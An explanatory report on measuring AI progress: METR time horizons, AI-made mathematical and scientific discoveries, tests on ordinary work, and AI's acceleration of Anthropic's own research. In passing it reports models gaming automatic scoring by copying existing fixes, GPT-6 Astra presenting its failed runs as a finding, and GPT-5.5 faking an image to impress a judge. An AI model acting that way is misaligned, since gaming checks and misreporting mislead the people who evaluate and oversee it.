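Kwa, West and colleagues at METR published the first results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at reasoning, using tools and adapting to their mistakes.

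A model that cannot recover from errors and gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its reliability to 99.5% per step doubles that length to 138 steps, even if the model learns no new skills.

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes an increase from 170 tasks to 228, and from 14 to 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more. The revision changed individual estimates noticeably. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon had been 4 hours 50 minutes, the number quoted in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), and it became 5 hours 20 minutes. These are some of the new estimates, with one for Claude Opus 4.6 that METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026):

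| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

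The ranges widen because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. Cotra reports that METR had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take over 8 hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In April the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could tell whether the latest jump was a real acceleration or a statistical artefact. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

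METR updated the measure on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The updated doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
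| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

These differences matter a great deal to anyone who extends the trend for several years. They partly reflect which tasks METR used. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the trend between them became steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

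But the change of tasks cannot explain all of the speed-up. On the old tasks alone, the doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The doubling time in recent years has very probably been shorter than the original estimate of seven months. The 89-day estimate is much less certain, because it covers a short period and depends on long tasks, of which METR had too few.

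### How accurate the hours are

A time horizon is only as accurate as the human times it is based on. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The gap was largest among the longest tasks, which matter most for recent models. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that about 230 tasks covered lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the estimates depend heavily on which types of task happened to be common at a given length. The resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction.

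The growth rate is more robust than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

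This makes sense, because an error that changes every task's length by the same proportion cancels out of the growth rate. Suppose three successive models have time horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, and METR then learns that every task takes people half as long as it thought. The time horizons become 30 minutes, 1 hour and 2 hours, and they still double at each step. Only an error whose proportion varies with task length would alter the trend. ErnestScribbler raises one such possibility, that stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, and the public data cannot rule it out. If so, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would be understating the growth.

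Two other biases affect the time horizons in opposite directions. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, although the people who failed might have needed much longer. Taking the failures into account raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. But the people METR times are new to the task and lack the background an employee would have. METR says its times are probably too long for an expert doing similar work in their own job. It compares its 2-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours, and an experienced employee who knows the project might need much less time.

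### Whether each doubling is equally hard

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in the equation with a flexible function f, which could rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

The fitted function relating how long a task takes people to how difficult it is for AI is close to a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian tested both methods on tasks left out of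 the fitting, theirs predicted success better on all 12 of their measures.

The correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their plot of each model's estimated ability, α, on a suitable scale was almost identical to METR's chart. The chart therefore seems to reflect models' ability at this kind of task well, even where the conversion into minutes is poor.

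The finding is more troubling for forecasts, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the nearly straight relationship will continue beyond 30 hours, the upper limit of the tasks they analysed. A task can take people longer because it is harder or because there is more of it. If a programmer needs one week to update 50 similar files and two weeks to update 100, the second job takes twice as long but no more skill. METR tries to exclude such cases by requiring a task to be one coherent piece of work. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. But many real month-long projects are long for both reasons, so a doubling from one month to two could be a small step for AI or a very large one.

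### Cheating and the software around the model

Because a program scores each task, a model can pass without doing the work, as when a coding agent copies a fix from a later version of the software. METR searches for such cases with keywords and other AI models, and people then review the suspicious attempts and correct the scores. In its January revision, METR also removed or rewrote some tasks that were easy to exploit. These checks should catch crude cheating, but longer tasks give reviewers much more work to inspect and make subtle shortcuts easier to miss.

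The opposite worry is that METR tests models under worse conditions than programmers use them in. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress during 2025 came from the software around the models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and objects that METR does not test them. METR now lists both among the set-ups it chooses from before a full test. The choice of set-up can affect the results. When METR moved five models to a new testing system in January, two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse than on the old one. But the changes were small compared with the growth in task length from minutes to hours.

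### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the benchmark has become a leading indicator of AI progress even though its design is not good enough for that use. METR itself claims much less for the benchmark. It says that an 8-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. In the original study, models did worse on messier tasks. In a later one, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check, which can miss problems such as code that is too confusing for a colleague to maintain.

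The critics are therefore right that a 12-hour time horizon does not mean a model can do 12 hours of a typical employee's work. Naam (2026) makes a similar point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. The trend is still good evidence about self-contained tasks whose results can be checked, which include much of programming.

The time horizon is only an indirect measure of how much human training AI needs. A longer horizon means that people can give fewer instructions during a job, but it doesn't show how many examples, practice tasks and scoring programs people supplied beforehand.

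### Tasks that require judgement

For its November update, METR also tried tasks that have no automatic score. It chose tasks that matter for automating AI research, where much of the job is deciding what is worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of two of these tasks.

In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers, who design such tests themselves, scored the designs. A good design has to measure something important, resist cheating and be practical to run, and a model can't find out whether it has succeeded by running a program. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

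In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is similar to what researchers do when they judge whether a colleague's reasoning holds up. METR had already used related tasks on individual models. In September, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a conceptual reasoning test called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation and an open-ended research task that ended in a written report.

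Models are improving at designing tests, however. A year earlier, METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", and it rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design may narrowly pass the bar without being one that METR's staff would choose to run, which would reconcile this rating with the finding that none of the designs was useful. The models are still well short of a good researcher.

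These ratings cannot be turned into a doubling time because they are grades given by people, not task lengths. Two grades a year apart are also little evidence of how fast models improved between them or afterwards. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

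The ratings also do not show why the designs improved. The cause could be training on mathematics and code, or the marking criteria that companies pay experts to write. Researchers could test this by training a model only on tasks with automatic scores and seeing whether its test designs improve too.

For now, even the newest models are worse at judgement than at verifiable tasks. In its November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026), METR rated the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

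### Time horizons in other fields

METR has also repeated its analysis outside its usual software tasks and found similar exponential growth, but very different time horizons. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do a day's work in one field might manage only a few minutes' or seconds' worth in another.

If time horizons in two fields grow at similar rates, the gap between them amounts to a delay. Suppose a model's time horizon is 8 hours in programming and 7.5 minutes in another field, which is 64 times shorter. If growth continued, the other field would reach 8 hours after six doublings. That would take two years at one doubling every four months, or three and a half years at one every seven months. A large gap today can therefore mean a delay that is short compared with a career or a pension plan.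 The calculation doesn't apply to a field where progress is much slower, and METR has not shown that the similar growth rates extend to work such as nursing or management.

In some fields, the time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and concluded that the time horizon was not a sound measure there. This may be because a person can have to watch an hour of film to answer a question that a single scene makes obvious. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may also need a different measure.

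## Observations of real work and of new discoveries

Most of the tests described so far use problems that somebody has already solved, so the testers know the answers. In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that nobody had solved before, including one of the most famous in mathematics. In the same months, the best models failed every task in a test drawn from the everyday work of a small research organisation.

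### New results in mathematics, physics and biology

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and study blood flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that they do. The proof constructs a vortex in a fluid acted on by a smooth outside force. The vortex spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

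By OpenAI's account, its staff supplied none of the proof but did much of what a research director does. On 1 September they heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they told some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. About 100 agents soon settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other prize problems and showed them the new solution. They also passed the best ideas from group to group. The successful group, of roughly 10,000 agents, finished 88 hours after the start. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes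 the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which included decades of mathematics. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026), from a Spanish mathematics blog, argues that nobody should forget Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa, whose work on the problem came first. The rumours came from a project by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved another version of the problem, for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks whether researchers can safely use these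 companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. The dispute shows how hard it is to trace human input once models learn from their users.

When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays where it is. That line is an invariant subspace, a smaller flat part of a space that a transformation maps into itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum physics, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a transformation with no such subspace.

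According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research model found the proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier it had read a construction from an OpenAI result on a related, easier problem, and it changed how the pieces of that construction fit together. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording.

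In 2013 the mathematicians Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced that every such transformation does have an invariant subspace, but they withdrew their paper after a gap was found within days. A Lean check rules out gaps of that kind, but it can't show that the formal statement matches the original problem. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself ran the proof through three separate checking programs, then expanded its definitions and confirmed that they match the original problem.

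The other two results are in physics and biology. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation from his old field that seemed out of reach because of the computation it required. He had tried something similar and knew it was hard. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, describes how Claude had done it a month later. The answer is a very precise formula for how particles scatter in a simplified theory of particle physics.

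OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that general-purpose models design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Proteins that bind to a chosen target are useful as drugs. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins for five targets. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, an AI model built for protein design, reported 19%, but the two models were not compared in the same trial. In a second round, which tested rewritten parts of existing antibodies, 128 of 182 sequences bound in one set and 179 of 272 in another.

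People set the protein targets and ran the laboratory tests. In the first round, specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and chose which candidates to test. The protein result is therefore weaker evidence of what a general model can do alone than the two proofs are.

### What the discoveries say about generality

These results avoid the main weakness of test scores, because nobody could have trained a model on a proof that did not yet exist. OpenAI and Anthropic also did not build these models specifically for fluid dynamics, Hilbert space theory or protein design. RFdiffusion can only design proteins, whereas a GPT-6 model can also write software or explain a contract.

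The discoveries cover a narrower range than the list of subjects suggests. Three of the four results are mathematics or calculation, and a program could check both proofs. Laboratory tests also showed fairly clearly whether the protein designs worked. The discoveries show that AI can go beyond existing human answers in fields where success is easy to recognise, but they provide little evidence about other fields.

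They also give no success rate. According to Scientific American, AI companies search the mathematical literature for open problems their models can solve, and often find easy ones that people had assumed were hard. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in the article that a problem's reputation for difficulty can deter people from trying it, so it stays unsolved. This explanation fits obscure conjectures better than Navier–Stokes, which had attracted serious effort for decades. But even in that case, OpenAI started on every open prize problem and announced a solution to one. A single discovery can refute a claim that AI can never do something, but measuring a trend in discoveries requires knowing how many problems the companies tried, at what cost, and how those numbers changed.

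### How models do at ordinary jobs

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capability index.

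Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each task has a rubric listing what a human employee would have to get right, so a score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements. Epoch AI would be happy to hand a task over to AI only at a score of 100%.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still put too much information in a chart. In November the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, settled for their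 first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that they would struggle to correct its flaws even with more time.

The November headline makes models look slightly worse than they are. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. When tasks are removed from a test once AI can do them, the results will always cover only the tasks that AI still fails.

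The two rounds are also too small to show a trend. The best Claude model rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, while the best GPT model stayed at 65%. With so few tasks, all from one organisation, the results on two or three of them could account for much of the difference.

The Remote Labor Index is better for that purpose because researchers have repeated it for longer. It gives AI systems whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and counts how many results a client would accept. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. This is a sixfold increase in nine months on work much less tidy than a coding test, but the best model still fails five projects out of six. The index covers only work that a client can order online and receive as files.

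### Timing software developers

METR has measured how much AI helps people who already know a job, rather than whether it can do the job alone. Developers list their tasks in advance, and METR randomly decides for each task whether they may use AI. METR (2026) reports results from a trial in early 2025 and a second that began that August. Negative numbers mean that AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
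|---|---|---|
| Original group, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first result drew attention because experienced programmers had worked more slowly with AI. The tools they used are now nearly two years old. The second trial covered more than 800 tasks, and both of its estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero.

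METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the most enthusiastic users of AI did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total for all ten tasks from 38 hours to 19.1, a saving of about half. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured total falls only from 18 hours to 17.1, a saving of 5%.

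Paying developers $50 an hour instead of $150 probably discouraged participation too. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. The trials are therefore poor evidence of how fast AI's usefulness to programmers is growing, although METR believes AI became more useful to them between early 2025 and early 2026.

In November, METR tried a study design in which nobody had to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave all participants the same job, making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. It randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in 8, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

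That is a large gain from replacing one model with another released a few months later. But it comes from a pilot with a single task, whose running time anyone can measure. The pilot can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI, or whether a newer model helps as much with a research article. Repeating the same task with each new model would give a much better trend than the earlier trials could.

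### Why a model can solve a famous problem and fail at a chart

One reason is that a correct proof is much easier to recognise than a good chart. This makes verifiable rewards possible during training, and once the model is in use, a checker can reject its failed proofs before anyone sees them.

Attempts to build such checks for ordinary work have gone badly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that opened each project file and decided whether a client would accept it. Its designers tuned it to agree overall with human judges on four earlier models, but it then badly overrated the two newest models. Appearances can also mislead a judge. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of its 3D model. Software has automatic tests, but they miss many problems. METR's *Notes*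 reports that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

A low success rate also matters less when a reliable check can identify the successes. If each protein design has a 10.9% chance of binding and the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 50 binds is 1 − 0.891⁵⁰, or 99.7%. The laboratory can test all 50 and keep any that bind. A manager who wants one research article would have to read all 50 drafts to pick the best, which might take longer than writing the article.

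The Navier–Stokes effort took this approach on a large scale. The agents used about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, which the programmer Simon Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. A company may pay that much for a historic proof, but not for routine work such as an expense report.

Ordinary jobs also depend on knowledge nobody has written down. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, by contrast, fully specifies what counts as an answer. The developers in METR's second trial had a median of ten years' experience, and much of what they knew about their projects was probably undocumented. Epoch AI's designers know when a chart has too much on it, and giving the model examples did not fully convey this. Longer memory and access to a company's files should help with missing facts but may help less with taste.

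Finally, most of these discoveries began with a question that people already knew was worth asking. Mathematicians had spent decades working out which problems mattered, and OpenAI's staff decided where to concentrate the effort. When planning research projects in Epoch AI's tasks, models suggested promising directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Kinniment and colleagues found a similar weakness when models designed new tests of AI.

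None of these obstacles has to be permanent, and an all-or-nothing standard can hide progress against them. Suppose a job has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per requirement, it completes 0.02% of jobs without a fault. At 82% it completes 2%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. The share of jobs that need no correction would stay near zero through most of the improvement and then rise quickly. Hong and colleagues expect something like this, in which people hand over each task once AI passes a threshold. They also warn that models may have met the easier requirements first, in which case the last few percentage points could take much longer than the first 65.

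## Observations inside AI companies: how far AI speeds up its own development

Replacing human research labour would change the pace of AI progress more than replacing any other human input. An AI that finds better training methods could reduce the examples, tasks and computing power that every later model needs, whereas an AI that marks algebra problems saves only the cost of marking. AI research acceleration is how much faster AI capability improves because AI systems do part of this research.

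AI companies have already handed much of their routine work to AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's own figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

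Anthropic's staff added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but it is hard to tell from such figures how much more research gets done. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. Surveys don't settle the question either. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents gave a median estimate that AI made them 3 times as fast, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In the same month, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately.

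### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR runs on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

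METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
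| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic estimates that it progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making almost two years of progress in one. The estimate depends partly on models the public has not seen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added to the data.

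METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the comparison with them misleading. METR also warns that the tests are becoming too easy for the best models, and that the result applies to well-specified tasks.

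METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. METR thinks other causes probably contributed to the first burst of acceleration in late 2025.

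### What Anthropic kept confidential

Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could help other AI developers. Readers cannot see key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Outsiders can look at the index scores and argue about the trend, as several have done, but they have to take METR's word for the 80% figure because its reasons are confidential. METR says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

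One reason to trust METR's judgement is that, according to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming a prior belief. But METR acknowledges that it needs the goodwill of AI companies for future access. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capability research.

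An earlier episode shows how much a public version can leave out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

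### Why faster researchers do not mean equally faster progress

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the confidential evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimates that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be multiplying research labour about tenfold, because labour is only one of several things that progress requires.

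Better software and more training computation both contribute to progress. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. For the total to double to four while computation still contributes one, software has to contribute three, which is three times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Software progress also requires experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train models with and without it, which takes computing power. If labour and experiment computation are equally important, a simple model is

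speed of software progress = √(research labour × experiment computation)

Doubling labour alone makes software progress about 1.41 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times, so Cotra's first estimate is 4 to 9 times the labour. She raises this to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but stresses that the figure could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

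Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration, meaning that AI helps as much as if employees did everything faster, including meetings and thinking. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because some work has to happen in order. A researcher often cannot choose the next experiment before seeing the result of the last one, and Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more.

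AI that speeds up only part of the job has a much smaller effect. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher at most doubles their output, because the other half, which includes deciding what to try, still takes as long. In a discussion of Kwa's note, one commenter said AI let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. METR likewise found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". This is consistent with how weak recent models are at designing tests of AI.

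Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. The agreement is weak support because Redwood Research thought an earlier staff report of 4 times was very unlikely to be right, and Cotra's estimate would change a great deal if experiments mattered more or less than she assumes.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

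Karthik Tadepalli, an AI governance researcher, accepts the acceleration but gives AI less of the credit. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power, so that they can test their extra ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models, which is separate from the computation used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt:

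software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment computation)^0.45

If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also provides K times the computation, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to computation. This assumes that Anthropic could expand experiments this easily. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of his post, he concedes that AI would account for the full 80% if the cost of extra computation rose about 2.5 times with every doubling.

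Part of this dispute is about definitions, since the company would have bought the extra computation because of AI. The dispute still matters for forecasts because a company can copy a better AI model cheaply, but has to pay for more chips or take them from other uses.

A more fundamental objection is that AI's help with research may have contributed little to the speedup. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have expanded the same kind of reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

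This explanation fits the public scores well, and METR agrees that other causes influenced the start of the acceleration. If it is correct, progress need not keep accelerating. METR's confidential evidence may rule it out, but the public cannot check that evidence. New data should help, because progress would settle at a steady, faster pace after a one-time change in training, whereas growing help from AI should make it accelerate further.

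In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a single jump when Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, arrived. A jump from moving to a larger model would not recur every year, but even on this reading, progress after the jump is 1.63 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's progress has likely sped up, and AI likely contributed, but the evidence does not show that AI was the main cause.

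### When faster research feeds on itself

If AI improves AI research, the resulting better AI can improve research further. But improvements also get harder to find, as with the removal of duplicate web pages from training data, which a company can do only once. Economists have a standard model for these opposing effects. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI:

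speed of improvement = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A can stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that one chip can do. R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly further gains get harder. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

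g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the equation gives

g ∝ A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for speeding up as r > 1, where r = λ ÷ β is the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues call a dramatic acceleration of this kind a software-driven intelligence explosion.

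In these two invented cases, β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months:

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 1.5 (λ = 0.75) | r = 0.5 (λ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 10.1 months | 14.3 months |
| Third | 8.5 months | 17.0 months |
| Fourth | 7.1 months | 20.2 months |
| Fifth | 6.0 months | 24.0 months |

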